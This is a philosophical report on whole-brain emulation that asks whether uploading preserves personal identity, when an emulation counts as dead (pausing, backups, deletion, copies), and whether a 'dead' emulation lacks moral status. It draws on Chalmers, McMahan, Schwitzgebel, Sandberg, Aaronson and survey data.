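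In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker distinguishes types from tokens. A novel is a type and each printed copy is a token, so the novel survives when one copy burns. Walker argues that uploading loses the token person but saves the type, and that it may be worth doing anyway. The Oxford Uehiro Centre suggests asking whether what matters to the patient continues, rather than whether the patient strictly survives. Both may be sensible advice for someone facing death, but they concede much of the objection that the scanned person dies, because that particular person may be gone.

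Philosophers are divided on a similar case, a teletransporter that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. In a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40.1 per cent of philosophers considered this death and 35.2 per cent considered it survival. I expect fewer would say that a person survives emulation, since the teletransporter at least produces a living human being.

In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth imagines grandchildren concluding that people who rejected brain preservation and uploading died because of a philosophical mistake. If Olson is right, people who chose a scan while they were still healthy could die because of the opposite mistake, though someone scanned after legal death has much less to lose.

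### Replacing the brain a neuron at a time

Chalmers also gives an argument for optimism about survival. Suppose surgeons replace one per cent of a patient's brain each month with electronic parts that do exactly the same work. The patient seems to survive the first month, and no later month looks more dangerous than the first. After a hundred months the whole brain is electronic, and if the patient survived every step, they have survived the whole replacement. Now suppose the surgeons work faster and finish in a day, or in a second. If speed makes no difference, the patient should survive a destructive scan too.

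Chalmers is fairly confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, but less sure about destructive uploading. McMahan's view gives a reason to doubt that a person would survive even gradual uploading. A patient might survive losing one per cent of their brain but be gone after losing ninety, even if no single operation killed them. Speed might also matter, because a replacement part that has worked alongside natural neurons for months is more plausibly part of that brain than one just added.

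The whole-brain criterion is hard to apply here because the patient is awake and talking throughout. The criterion is never met if a brain function continues for as long as something in the patient's head performs it. If only living tissue can perform a brain function, the criterion is met near the end, while the patient may still be talking, when surgeons remove the last group of natural neurons that performs one. A single neuron hardly performs a brain function by itself, so this would happen slightly before the last replacement, and nobody could say exactly when.

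On the living-tissue reading, the time of death would also depend on the order in which the surgeons replaced the parts of the brain. If they left the hypothalamus until last, a few cells that help regulate the body's water would keep the patient legally alive, even though the parts of the brain used for thinking were already electronic. A doctor who examined the patient just before and just after the supposed death would find the same reflexes. It seems more reasonable to conclude that the criterion doesn't fit this case than that the patient died while talking. Zeleznikow-Johnston's *What Is Death?* quotes a prominent defender of the whole-brain view who wrote in 1998 that a synthetic brain "would force us to alter completely our concepts of death and personhood".

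At this point the patient has an electronic brain in a living body, and leaving the body takes another step. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) gave 1,007 people a story in which tiny robots replace a scientist's neurons one by one and copy his brain's functions to a computer. The robots then shut down, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. If nobody can restart the robots, the shutdown meets the whole-brain criterion on either reading, because nothing in his head works any more.

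The transfer to the computer is still a copy, however gradual the earlier replacement was, so the duplication objection applies to it. Laakasuo and colleagues used a story in which the body dies so that participants wouldn't think about two copies of the same mind. They measured moral approval, rather than belief in survival, on a scale from 1 to 7. Approval averaged 4.58 among people who believed in no afterlife and 3.91 among those who believed in one.

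The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed a method that might keep consciousness going during the transfer. As the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes it, surgeons would separate the two halves of the brain and connect each to an artificial half. If consciousness spread into the artificial halves, surgeons could disconnect them from the natural halves and join them to each other. But this would leave three conscious beings, the two natural halves and the new digital mind, so keeping consciousness continuous doesn't prevent duplication.

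### Would emulation reverse the loss of brain function?

The usual route to emulation starts with a preserved brain, which is inactive. More distinguishes two senses of "dead". A car that won't start is dead in the sense that it isn't working, though a mechanic may be able to fix it. A crushed car is dead in the sense that no one can fix it. A preserved brain is dead in the first sense. Whether it is also dead in the second may depend on what we count as fixing it.

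Repairing a brain would be an easier case than emulating it. IEET's *The Death of Death* predicts that stem cells, drugs and gene therapy will repair some brains that would now meet the clinical criteria for brain death. If that happened, the loss of function would have been reversible, because the same brain would be working again.

By the time an emulation runs, the original brain has been cut into thin slices and will never work again. Even if the emulation performs the same functions on a computer, that doesn't restore them in the original brain.

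The possibility of emulation can't be used to show that the source person survives, because it makes the loss of brain function reversible only if they do survive. This holds even if the function matters and the organ doesn't. A pump can take over from a patient's heart because it moves that patient's blood, but an emulation can take over the patient's thinking only if it is the patient, which is the point in dispute.

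If death is a "permanent" loss of function, as it is increasingly defined, whether someone has died could depend on later events. Suppose two patients lose all brain function on the same day, and only one has paid to be emulated. If emulation counted as restoring brain function, that patient's loss might not be permanent, and doctors couldn't know whether the patient had died until the company emulated them or went bankrupt. American doctors could avoid this problem by certifying both deaths on the circulatory criterion instead.

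### Information-theoretic death

In *Information-Theoretic Death*, Merkle proposes that a person is dead when the structures that encode memory and personality are "so disrupted that it is no longer possible in principle to recover them", regardless of whether the brain is working. Someone who has a heart attack and is cremated is dead by this standard, but someone whose heart stopped an hour ago may not be. Merkle distinguishes this from legal death, which can apply to a living person, as it did to Donald Miller.

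This criterion could put death hours or days later than the law does, though nobody knows how many connections between neurons a brain can lose before the person is gone. Zeleznikow-Johnston reports that these connections, called synapses, are still clearly identifiable at least four hours after blood flow stops. McKenzie and colleagues asked people who work in brain preservation when at least 95 per cent of the synapses in a cooled brain would become impossible to trace. Most put the point at which this becomes as likely as not between three hours and five days after cardiac arrest.

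The main attraction of Merkle's criterion is that it avoids relative irreversibility, because better technology can't change whether a particular brain counts as dead. Zeleznikow-Johnston compares declaring people dead according to the equipment at hand to calling edible food spoiled because there is no refrigerator nearby. Cerullo thinks progress in resuscitation is heading towards a limit set by the loss of information.

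Cerullo goes further and argues that preservation followed by emulation would be a life-saving medical procedure, which patients should be free to choose. He expects a successful emulation of a mouse to provide overwhelming evidence that the procedure is reversible. But a mouse emulation that remembered its way through a maze would show only that the information had survived, since it would remember the maze equally well if the original mouse were still alive. Cerullo's medical argument depends on philosophical questions about identity that he leaves mostly to other work.

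Merkle reasons that if someone's memory and personality can be inferred, then restoring the person to a working state must also be possible in principle. This step is doubtful because, although someone might use the information to repair the original brain and restore its function, emulating the brain means using it to build something else. Similarly, a builder with complete plans of a demolished house can build an identical one, but the first house was still demolished.

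Taken literally, the criterion also implies that someone whose brain was destroyed by scanning isn't dead as long as the scan files are complete and readable. The same would be true of someone who had a good non-destructive scan a year before a fire destroyed their brain. They would have lost a year of memories, but most of the information would still be on a disk. Few people would say that this person wasn't dead. The criterion seems better suited to deciding when to give up on repairing a brain than to deciding who is alive.

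In *The Future of Death*, Hughes expects rights to depend increasingly on consciousness rather than on having a breathing human body. He still thinks the law will keep treating preserved people as dead for practical reasons, but will give them more rights as revival becomes more likely. He compares them to soldiers missing in action, whose wives may remarry and whose heirs may settle the estate before they come home. He adds that a revived person who had lost too much memory might count as someone new.

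The comparison with a missing soldier who comes home suits a repaired brain better than an emulation. The soldier's family can be fairly sure that he is the same man, but an emulation that claimed the scanned person's house would first have to show that it was that person.

### What neuroscientists and practitioners think

Even if information is what matters, a preserved brain might not contain enough of it. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, a 2026 paper, describes this as unresolved. It cites experiments in which nematode worms kept learned behaviour after scientists froze and revived them. But one of the paper's authors ran that study, and nobody has independently replicated it. The worm also has about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain. Finally, the scientists revived the original worms, which would not happen to the person whose brain was emulated.

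Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024. Thirty-three were specialists in how brains store memories, and the other 279 came from a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They considered an animal brain preserved under ideal conditions with chemical fixation followed by deep cooling. The median estimates were:

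- a 41 per cent chance that someone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from the brain
- a 40 per cent chance that someone could in theory create an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour
- a 62 per cent chance of such an emulation if researchers also had detailed recordings of the animal's living brain cells.

Answers to the question about decoding memories clustered around 75 per cent and 10 per cent, so respondents were divided and the median wasn't a typical answer. The response rate was 12.1 per cent among the specialists and 7.3 per cent among the others, and people interested in the topic may have been more likely to reply. Respondents weren't asked whether the emulation would be conscious or would be the same individual. The median respondent expected the first human emulation in about 2125.

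McKenzie and colleagues did ask about survival. In 2025 they invited 46 people who work in brain preservation or related research, care, funding and advocacy, and 22 replied. The question was whether an emulation made as well as possible would revive them, with their experience continuing. (Anyone not interested in preservation could answer for someone who had signed up for it.)

| Would emulation be revival? | Respondents | Share |
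|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully yes | 13 | 59% |
| Leaning yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Leaning no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully no | 4 | 18% |

McKenzie and colleagues recruited respondents through a conference on preservation and their own professional networks, and they acknowledge that people who choose this work are likely to be optimistic about it. Only 22 people replied, so one person changing their mind would move a result by almost five percentage points. The survey is therefore poor evidence that emulation would be survival, but it shows that even people who hope for revival disagree about whether it would be.

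Cerullo predicts that most people will accept emulation as a way to survive once the first emulated human reports being the same person. That report would prove little. As one respondent's comment suggests, a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while a faithful emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would probably be unhappy to learn what it was running on. An emulation of someone who was still alive could also report being the same person, and the source person could dispute it.

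## When would an emulation itself be dead?

If lacking a heartbeat doesn't make an emulation dead, something else presumably could. We assume for now that a running emulation is conscious. If it isn't, there is nobody in it to die, whatever happens to the files. Theories about organisms don't apply to software, so "dead" here means that a person has ended, in McMahan's sense.

### Pausing and saving

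In a paused emulation, every modelled neuron keeps its last value in the computer's working memory. Function has ceased as completely as in a brain-dead patient, but engineers can restart the computation. The emulation would then carry on, even from the middle of a word, without noticing a gap, and would lose only time with other people. The nearest human case is deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, which patients survive.

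A power cut would wipe the computer's working memory, so for a longer pause engineers would save the emulation's state to a disk. Whether the emulation loses anything depends on what the file contains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a view on which lasting identity lies in memories and personality traits, presumably encoded in the brain's structure and dynamics. On this view, moods and hormonal effects are passing states that depend mainly on the rest of the body. If that is right, a file without the simulated body's hormone levels would restore the same person in a different mood. If the file lacked the neurons' momentary activity, the emulation might also lose its train of thought, and perhaps its memory of the last few minutes before the save.

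A pause that never ends is harder to classify. Suppose the company that ran the emulation goes bankrupt, and the emulation sits on a disk in a warehouse and nobody ever runs it again. The loss of function is permanent but not irreversible. In a hospital this distinction rarely matters for long, because a brain without circulation soon decays and the loss becomes irreversible too, but a disk might stay readable for decades.

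### Deletion and corruption

Deleting a file often removes only the record of where its data is, and the data remains until something overwrites it. Until then, the loss of a deleted emulation isn't irreversible, though it may be permanent if nobody tries to recover the file.

Anyone who thinks an emulation can die should count it as dead once every running copy, every saved state and the original brain scan are gone, because nothing is left to restore. If only the scan survives, engineers could build another emulation from it, but that emulation would remember nothing that had happened since the scan.

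Corrupted data is more like a brain injury. The emulation might keep running but no longer recognise faces, or it might not run at all. Engineers could repair the damage from an intact backup, but the emulation would lose whatever had happened since the backup was made. If the backup were damaged too, it might be unclear whether the restored emulation was the same person. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, considers this problem for conscious AI persons in general. He thinks small imperfections would surely be acceptable, since people change in small, arbitrary ways from day to day, but a very different restored person would merely resemble the original, and he sees this as a matter of degree.

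| Event | Has function ceased? | Can anyone undo the loss? | What the emulation loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Yes | Yes, while the memory has power | Time |
| Stop with the state saved | Yes | Yes, while the file is readable | Time, and anything the file leaves out |
| Restore from an older backup | It ceased, then resumed from an earlier state | No, unless someone also saved the later state | Everything since the backup |
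| Delete one of several copies | Yes, in that copy | No, for anything only that copy held | Everything since the copies split |
| Delete all copies, saved states and scans | Yes | No, after overwriting | Everything |
| Corruption | Partly or wholly | Yes, with an intact backup | Some memories or abilities, perhaps all |

### Restoring a backup from noon

Suppose engineers back up an emulation at noon. It runs until someone deletes it at six, and the engineers restore it from the noon backup at seven. Noon seems a moment ago to the restored emulation. Nobody saved its state at six, so the loss of those six hours is irreversible.

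On one view, an emulation restored from a backup may have lost an afternoon's memories, but it has not died. People who take certain sedatives may also forget an afternoon, and nobody thinks they died. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Shriya, an AI person with a robot body, who is destroyed in a parachuting accident in August and restored from a backup made in March. She has missed five months and will need to retake her knitting course. He compares her to a video game character who loses some progress and returns to a save point.

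The comparison with sedatives isn't exact, though. The sedated patient's brain at six is the same brain that wakes up later, without some memories, but nothing in the emulation's state at six affects the emulation that starts at seven. If the emulation decided at five to forgive its brother, the restored emulation never made that decision, rather than having made it and forgotten.

The other verdict is that someone died at six. Suppose the engineers had started the noon backup on a second computer straight away. Two emulations would have spent the afternoon apart, and deleting the first at six would not look like memory loss, because the second would have forgotten nothing. Yet the first emulation's afternoon ends just as it did in the original case, and the two cases differ only in when the backup started running.

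Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya using a similar comparison to argue that she shouldn't go to prison for a crime committed after her backup was made. One of his readers objects that people could then commit crimes and escape punishment by restoring themselves from backups. That is a good reason to hold the restored emulation liable, but it doesn't settle whether anyone died.

I think both verdicts describe something real. The life that began long before noon continues, with an afternoon missing, but the emulation at six had plans for the evening, and nobody who remembers making them will carry them out. If the engineers had warned it a minute before six, it isn't obvious how worried it should have been. In Cold Takes' *what counts as death*, Holden Karnofsky says he wouldn't mind being vaporised and copied elsewhere, because other Holdens constantly replace him anyway. An emulation that agreed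 with him might regret only losing the afternoon.

According to *Identity, the badness of death, and a life-processes basis*, McMahan thinks the badness of a death varies with the person's psychological continuity with their future. At six the emulation had strong psychological ties to the evening it would otherwise have had, so if it died, the short time since the backup doesn't make its death a minor loss. The loss is small only if the restored emulation's future counts as its own.

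### Sandberg's partial deaths

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, an interview about his paper *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg suggests that an emulation could die partially. He explains that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always involves the irreversible end of experience and identity. An emulation destroyed and then restored from a backup loses only its memories since that backup. Sandberg calls such events "partial deaths that do not seem as bad".

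On this account, restoring the noon backup is a very small partial death, and the older the backup, the larger the death. Schwitzgebel suggests that if Shriya's last backup was made when she was five, restoring it would be much more like death, because the restored child would probably grow up to be a very different person.

This fits what most people would care about, and it separates the loss from the suffering. If the emulation spent the afternoon in agony, restoring the noon backup would remove the memory, but the agony would still have happened. Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation could rightly volunteer for a painful and lethal experiment, knowing that a backup would replace it.

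The main difficulty with calling the death partial is that it assumes the restored emulation is the same individual as the deleted one. If it is a different individual, the deleted emulation's experience has stopped completely, and the existence of a very similar person at seven doesn't make its death partial. Sandberg could reply that strict identity matters less than how much of the person continues, but that may not reassure someone who fears their own death.

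In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from a paper on unusual AI persons, Schwitzgebel describes a related choice he calls the Death Dilemma. We can either keep a sharp boundary between life and death and accept that many deaths will matter much less than we are used to, or keep the idea that death matters a great deal and accept that it comes in degrees. Sandberg's account is an example of the second option.

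### Is every copy a separate person?

On Cerullo and Wiley's branching view, each copy is a separate person, so someone died at six even though the person who existed at noon continues in the restored emulation. *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* also defends the view that one person could become several distinct people.

The philosopher David Lewis instead holds that two people who will later separate both existed from the start and shared a single life until the split. If so, the person who died at six was as old as the one who survived. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* rejects this account and argues that personal identity itself permits branching.

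Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation based on scans of thousands of volunteers, and treat her copies as distinct people. Her developers test her, delete many copies and often return her to earlier states. Bradley and Saad accept that a person may survive some kinds of memory erasure and even division. But deleting a whole copy leaves nothing of that person, so the developers have plausibly destroyed many people wrongfully. Restoring the noon backup is hard to classify because it resembles both memory erasure and deletion.

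The view is least convincing for copies that have just split. If someone deletes a copy one second after the split, the world seems to lose almost nothing, but on the branching view a whole person has died. An argument in Kent's *Replication Ethics* (2017) could support this objection. Kent imagines running the life of Alice, a terminally ill 21-year-old, as several identical emulations on isolated computers. One intuition, which he calls replication futility, is that the extra runs add no value. If so, a run that differs only in a slightly altered pixel or two should add very little.

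A defender can answer that Kent asks whether to create extra copies, not whether to destroy existing ones. We may have no reason to have another child, but that doesn't make it acceptable to kill one. The newsletter Exolymph (2016) similarly argues that each identical copy is a self-aware mind, and that killing one isn't acceptable just because others are identical to it.

Counting copies is also a problem. Scott Aaronson, in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, imagines a computer that runs a brain simulation three times and takes the majority result to correct errors. If the three runs are three people, an engineer who turns one off has killed somebody, even though the emulation keeps talking without interruption. Kent also finds it hard in general to distinguish one run from several, since someone could treat each wire in a circuit as several thinner wires working in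 parallel.

These problems are much less serious for copies that have lived apart. After six hours in different conversations, the two emulations are easy to count. After twenty years, each might have its own spouse and career, and deleting one would seem much like an ordinary death. Schwitzgebel also considers duplicates who live apart for twenty years but remain almost identical. The death of one might still matter greatly, because its spouse loved that particular person. This suggests that how much copies differ isn't the only thing that matters.

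Someone who identifies a person mainly with their memories could object less to deletion. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this view to Hayworth and note that it could make deleting a branch permissible in some contexts, provided the memories persist. His view implies that very little would be lost if engineers could copy the afternoon's memories into the noon backup before deleting the other emulation, though a defender of branching would still say that somebody had died.

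### Aaronson on copyable minds

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, argues that how wrong it is to delete an emulation depends on whether other copies exist. He opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except possibly by their owner. He thinks the destruction is worse when what is lost is more valuable, took longer to create or is harder to replace. Deleting the last copy of an emulation should therefore count as murder, he argues, because society loses a unique store of knowledge and experience. If other copies exist, deleting one "seems at worst like property damage".

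An advantage of this account is that we can apply it without knowing whether the emulation is conscious. It also plausibly explains what is irreplaceable in the noon example. Someone who deletes the emulation at six destroys an afternoon's thoughts, and that loss matters more if the emulation proved a theorem at three.

But the account seems to misidentify what makes murder wrong. Murder wrongs the victim, and a hermit whose knowledge nobody would ever use has as much reason to object to being murdered as anyone else. The account's reasoning could also apply to human beings. Suppose a harmless scan of a living woman produced a perfect emulation, and someone then shot her. Most of her knowledge and personality would survive, but few people would call the shooting property damage.

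Aaronson can answer that a perfect copy of a human brain may be impossible. In quantum mechanics, no procedure can duplicate an arbitrary unknown state, and he conjectures that brains may amplify such states enough to affect behaviour. An emulation could then be an imperfect copy of the person scanned, but one that can itself be copied perfectly. This answer is consistent, but it makes the wrongness of killing a scanned person depend on an unsettled question in physics. The shooting would still seem to be murder even if human brains turned out to be copyable.

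In the later talk that includes the error-correction example, Aaronson also explores the possibility that a system is conscious only if it continually and irreversibly amplifies microscopic fluctuations in a way that may prevent exact copying. An ordinary digital emulation would then not be conscious, and deleting its last copy would kill nobody. He says he doesn't know whether this is correct, and he offers it mainly because it would resolve several puzzles about copied minds.

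### A criterion modelled on the UDDA

No legislature or professional body seems to have adopted a criterion of death for emulations. The following wording is an original construction, modelled on the UDDA, and has no legal or scientific standing:

> An emulation is dead if all its running processes have stopped and every saved state that preserves most of its memory and personality has been irreversibly lost. A determination of death must follow accepted engineering standards.

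Both conditions must hold, unlike in the UDDA, because an emulation that has stopped may only be paused. The second condition is adapted from the concept of information-theoretic death.

The criterion gives sensible results in the simpler cases. A paused emulation isn't dead, and an emulation is dead once every copy, saved state and scan of it is gone. In the noon example, the emulation doesn't die at six, because the backup preserves most of its memory and personality. This result is consistent with Sandberg's view that the loss is partial, although under the criterion only a complete loss counts as death.

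If someone had secretly deleted the backup at three, the emulation would not have noticed, but the deletion at six would have killed it. This seems right. Taking away a trapeze artist's safety net doesn't kill her, but it can make a later fall fatal. Schwitzgebel thinks that secretly deleting someone's backup would wrong them even if they never needed it.

The emulation on the warehouse disk is a harder case, because under this criterion it isn't dead as long as the disk is readable, even if nobody will ever run it again. If the criterion used "permanent" instead of "irreversible", the emulation would count as dead, but then its status, like that of a preserved brain, would depend on later events. An encrypted file with a lost key raises a similar problem, because the data still exists but nobody can use it.

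The criterion also works badly for separated copies. Suppose an emulation splits at a subjective age of sixty, and someone deletes one of the copies twenty years later. If the surviving copy counts as a saved state, nobody has died, because most of the shared memories remain. This ignores the deleted copy's last twenty years and the people who loved it. If only inactive files count, a backup protects an emulation from death only until someone starts running the backup, which seems arbitrary.

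Finally, suppose corruption destroys everything in the emulation and its backups except the modelled brainstem. The simulated body keeps breathing. Because some processes are still running, the emulation isn't dead under the criterion, although it may no longer be conscious. The UDDA has a similar problem with patients whose brains still regulate hormones. Engineers could count only the processes that support consciousness, but they would first need to know which ones do.

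## Does counting as dead settle an emulation's moral status?

None of the theories of death implies that a running emulation is dead. But it could still be labeled dead, perhaps because a court read the UDDA literally, or because the emulation is the source person and that person has a death certificate. The literal argument would then need separate support for the step from "this emulation is dead" to "this emulation lacks the moral status of a living person".

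### Why death usually matters

When a human being dies, several things normally stop together. The person no longer feels anything, so a pathologist doesn't need to anaesthetise a corpse. They also have no future that could go well or badly for them, and they no longer make choices that other people could respect or override.

In McMahan's terms, these losses mostly come with the death of the person, not the organism. If a body kept digesting and healing with nobody conscious in it, its eventual breakdown might upset the family, but it is harder to say the breakdown would be bad for the body.

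The dead keep some claims on us. We carry out their wills, and many people think it wrong to slander them. One explanation is that we owe these duties to the person who was once alive and cared about what would happen later. So the claim that the dead have no moral status is too strong even for ordinary corpses, though it is plausible that nobody can hurt, coerce or kill them.

Spelled out, the inference from death to a lack of moral status goes something like this:

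1. The dead have no experiences, interests or agency.
2. Nobody can wrong a being that has none of these in the ways they can wrong a living person.
3. The emulation is dead.
4. So nobody can wrong the emulation in those ways.

Calling an emulation dead doesn't settle its moral status, because "dead" has to mean the same thing in steps 1 and 3. If it means having no heartbeat or breath, step 3 may be true, but step 1 is only a generalisation about human bodies, and a conscious emulation would be an exception to it. If it means experience and agency have ended for good, step 1 is true by definition, but nobody can assert step 3 without first finding out whether the emulation is conscious.

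Suppose a conscious emulation is in pain and begs an engineer to stop the program causing it. Even if the emulation is legally dead, that gives the engineer no reason to keep the program running.

If the emulation isn't conscious, it may well have no moral status. But its lack of experience would explain this better than its lack of a pulse. A rock is a standard example of something without moral status, and *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, also uses it. We may crush a rock without any concern for the rock itself, and we don't need to establish that it is dead first.

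Calling an emulation dead could still do harm if people took the label at face value and used it as an excuse to mistreat the emulation. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* raises the possibility that people would treat a successful human emulation as a non-person and feel free to edit it destructively.

### Is being alive what matters?

One reply to the literal argument is that the criteria for death are used to settle practical questions about human bodies, such as when doctors may remove a heart. People would have to decide whether they may pause, copy, edit or delete an emulation, and the criteria don't help with that. This is a good reason not to rely on the criteria, but it doesn't show that an emulation has moral status.

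A defender of the literal argument could answer that the criteria have always been indicators of something deeper, the life of an organism, and that an emulation lacks this too. This answer has two versions, which are easy to confuse.

On the first view, only living things can matter morally. Some environmental ethicists connect moral status with life or naturalness. Gidney's undergraduate honours thesis, *The Moral Status of Whole Brain Emulations*, mentions theories on which something has moral standing because it occurs naturally and nobody created it. These theories would give standing to plants and microorganisms but not to artificial minds.

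Being alive could be sufficient for moral status without being necessary for it, and only the claim that it is necessary excludes an emulation that isn't alive. On that view, a conscious emulation's agony would not matter morally. If being alive were also sufficient, a patch of moss would have a claim on us while the emulation had none. Someone could hold this position consistently, but they would need to explain why metabolism matters so much when its absence makes no difference to how the agony feels.

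On the second version, only living things can be conscious, so life matters indirectly, as a precondition for having experiences. Some scientists defend this as a claim about how nature works. But it doesn't justify drawing a moral conclusion from an emulation's being dead. It implies that an emulation was never alive or conscious, which is different from having died, and the moral conclusion would rest on the absence of consciousness.

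### What gives something moral status?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a being matter morally for its own sake.

The most widely accepted ground for moral status is sentience, which in this report means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Sentience explains why hurting a mouse needs a justification even though a mouse can't argue for its rights. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that a sentient AI system, even one without language, would be more like a living animal than a stuffed toy. On this ground, an emulation that can suffer has some moral status, even if it has lost its memory and can't speak.

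Personhood, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky also call sapience, is a set of higher capacities such as self-awareness and responding to reasons. They hold that a system with both sentience and the sapience of a normal adult would have the same full moral status as a human being. An accurate emulation of an adult would show all the outward signs of sapience. It could make plans, change its mind in response to a good argument, and worry about what it was.

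But would sapience be enough without sentience? Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that this question has received little attention because we usually assume that any person is also sentient.

In a thought experiment that Gidney discusses at length, Peter Carruthers imagines Phenumb, who is much like the rest of us except that he feels nothing when he gets what he wants or fails to get it. When Phenumb reaches a goal, he still says it was worth achieving. Carruthers thinks we should sympathise with Phenumb when his projects fail and feel some impulse to help him, because having his desires go unfulfilled harms him regardless of how it feels. Carruthers extends this to beings that have preferences but no conscious experience at all.

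If Carruthers is right, an emulation that wanted to keep running would have a claim on us whether or not it was conscious. One reason for doubt is that Phenumb, the character in his example, still sees, hears and feels physical pain. Carruthers says these experiences are not essential to the example, but perhaps they are, because they make it easy to imagine somebody there to sympathise with. Without them, it is less clear that there is anyone to harm. Gidney argues against Carruthers that a conscious being has a significantly higher moral status than an otherwise identical being that is not conscious, has never been and could not be, and belongs to no conscious kind.

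A third ground for moral status is membership of the human species. If membership is biological, an emulation is excluded because it has no cells or genome. But a rule that only human beings matter would also exclude an intelligent alien who could suffer, and few people who thought about it would accept that.

Philosophers usually appeal to membership in a kind to explain why infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention the view that a being can qualify for moral status by belonging to a kind that *normally* has sentience or sapience. It isn't obvious which kind an emulation belongs to. Even a badly damaged emulation might qualify if it belongs with human minds, but it would not if it belongs with computer programs, at least while hardly any programs are sentient.

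Another view is that a being can gain status from its relation to someone who already has it. A widow might talk to her husband's emulation every evening, and her attachment could give us reason to protect it even if it felt nothing. But this view gives us no such reason to protect an emulation with no surviving friends or relatives, which may need protection more than the husband's emulation does.

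Being alive and being biologically human are the only grounds for moral status considered here that an emulation lacks no matter what its mind is like. They are also the least plausible as requirements for moral status.

### The principle of substrate non-discrimination

Under Bostrom and Yudkowsky's Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in substrate, which is what a being is made of or runs on. Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, had already compared favouring carbon over silicon to racism, the idea being that material, like skin colour, doesn't matter in itself.

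The comparison is strong if we grant the condition. If two people had just lost a child and felt exactly the same grief, it would be strange to comfort one and ignore the other after learning that the second had silicon in their head.

The condition is demanding, though. As Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out, the principle doesn't imply that a computer could be conscious or function as a human being does, and they accept that substrate matters if it affects sentience or functionality. So somebody who thinks that only living brains can be conscious can accept the principle and still deny that an emulation has moral status. Most of the disagreement about emulations is about whether they would meet the condition, so substrate non-discrimination doesn't settle the case, although people sometimes cite it as if it did.

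A companion principle holds that if two beings have the same functionality and experience, they have the same moral status, even if one was born and the other began as a file. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that we already think this about children conceived by in vitro fertilisation, and that even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned child would have the same moral status as any other. This also counts against the theory that only things nobody created have moral standing.

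Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza defend a similar position in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They propose that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, and they count both cognitive abilities and conscious experiences as psychological. Architecture matters only through its effects on these properties. Because social properties count, a biological person and an emulation might be treated differently if, for example, only one of them had a family. But having a heartbeat is neither a psychological nor a social property, so on this view it does not bear directly on moral status.

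Aaronson raises a different objection, that the moral status of emulations could differ from ours for practical reasons unrelated to "meat chauvinism". He suggests that even a program that passed for human in conversation would look "crude and automaton-like" if we could read, trace and copy its code. Substrate could then matter because it determines whether anyone can read, trace and copy the program.

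Being easy to copy is arguably a difference in how something functions, so this isn't quite a counterexample to the principle, but it does show how much the word "only" excludes. The objection is less convincing as a claim about moral status. Your headaches would hurt just as much if neuroscientists learned to trace every step by which your brain produced a sentence, even though you might then seem more like an automaton to them.

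### Why equal intelligence doesn't settle it

An emulation that matched its source person on every test of intelligence would meet part of the condition, but we still wouldn't know whether it had the same experiences, or any. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think we may be able to conceive of a system that is sapient and perhaps a person but has no conscious experience, though they leave open whether one is really possible. Pruss, in *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, similarly separates the question of whether robots will one day converse just as people do from whether this would be genuine personhood.

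We rarely worry about this with other human beings, because they behave as we do and have brains like ours. An emulation would also behave as we do, but it would have a model of a brain instead.

Asking the emulation whether it is conscious wouldn't help much, for the same reason that its claim to be the source person would prove little. A faithful copy of someone who used to say they were conscious would say the same thing whether or not it was conscious. A denial would be more surprising, but it might only show that the scan had gone wrong.

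### The functionalist case

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by how it responds to inputs, interacts with other states and produces behaviour, not by what it is made of. Cogburn explains in *The Simulation That Failed* that, on this view, uploading a mind means preserving the right causal organisation.

Sandberg lists functionalism among the philosophical assumptions on which the success of brain emulation depends, along with physicalism and "non-organicism", roughly the view that a mind doesn't need an organism. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes this list together with a short argument by Tyler Bancroft, which goes as follows:

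1. Neuroscientists generally accept that consciousness is a property or product of the brain.
2. The brain processes information through the combined activity of its cells, which obey the laws of physics.
3. Mathematics can represent physical systems as precisely as we like, and computers can solve the equations.
4. So computers can simulate the brain's activity, and we must consider the possibility that such a simulation would be conscious.

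Bancroft's conclusion is rightly modest, because a similar argument applies to the stomach. Digestion is a product of the stomach, stomach cells obey physics, and a computer can model them, but no model has ever digested food. The argument makes conscious simulation worth taking seriously, but we need functionalism to say that consciousness differs from digestion in this respect.

Chalmers uses gradual replacement to defend functionalism as well as survival. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do the same work, so you go on describing your experiences just as before. If you aren't conscious at the end, your experience either vanished all at once, when they swapped a single neuron, or faded gradually.

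It is hard to believe that one neuron could determine whether you have experience at all. But if your experience faded gradually, then at some stage you saw only a faint pink while sincerely insisting that you saw bright red, even though you were otherwise perfectly rational. Chalmers finds it more plausible that your experience stayed the same throughout.

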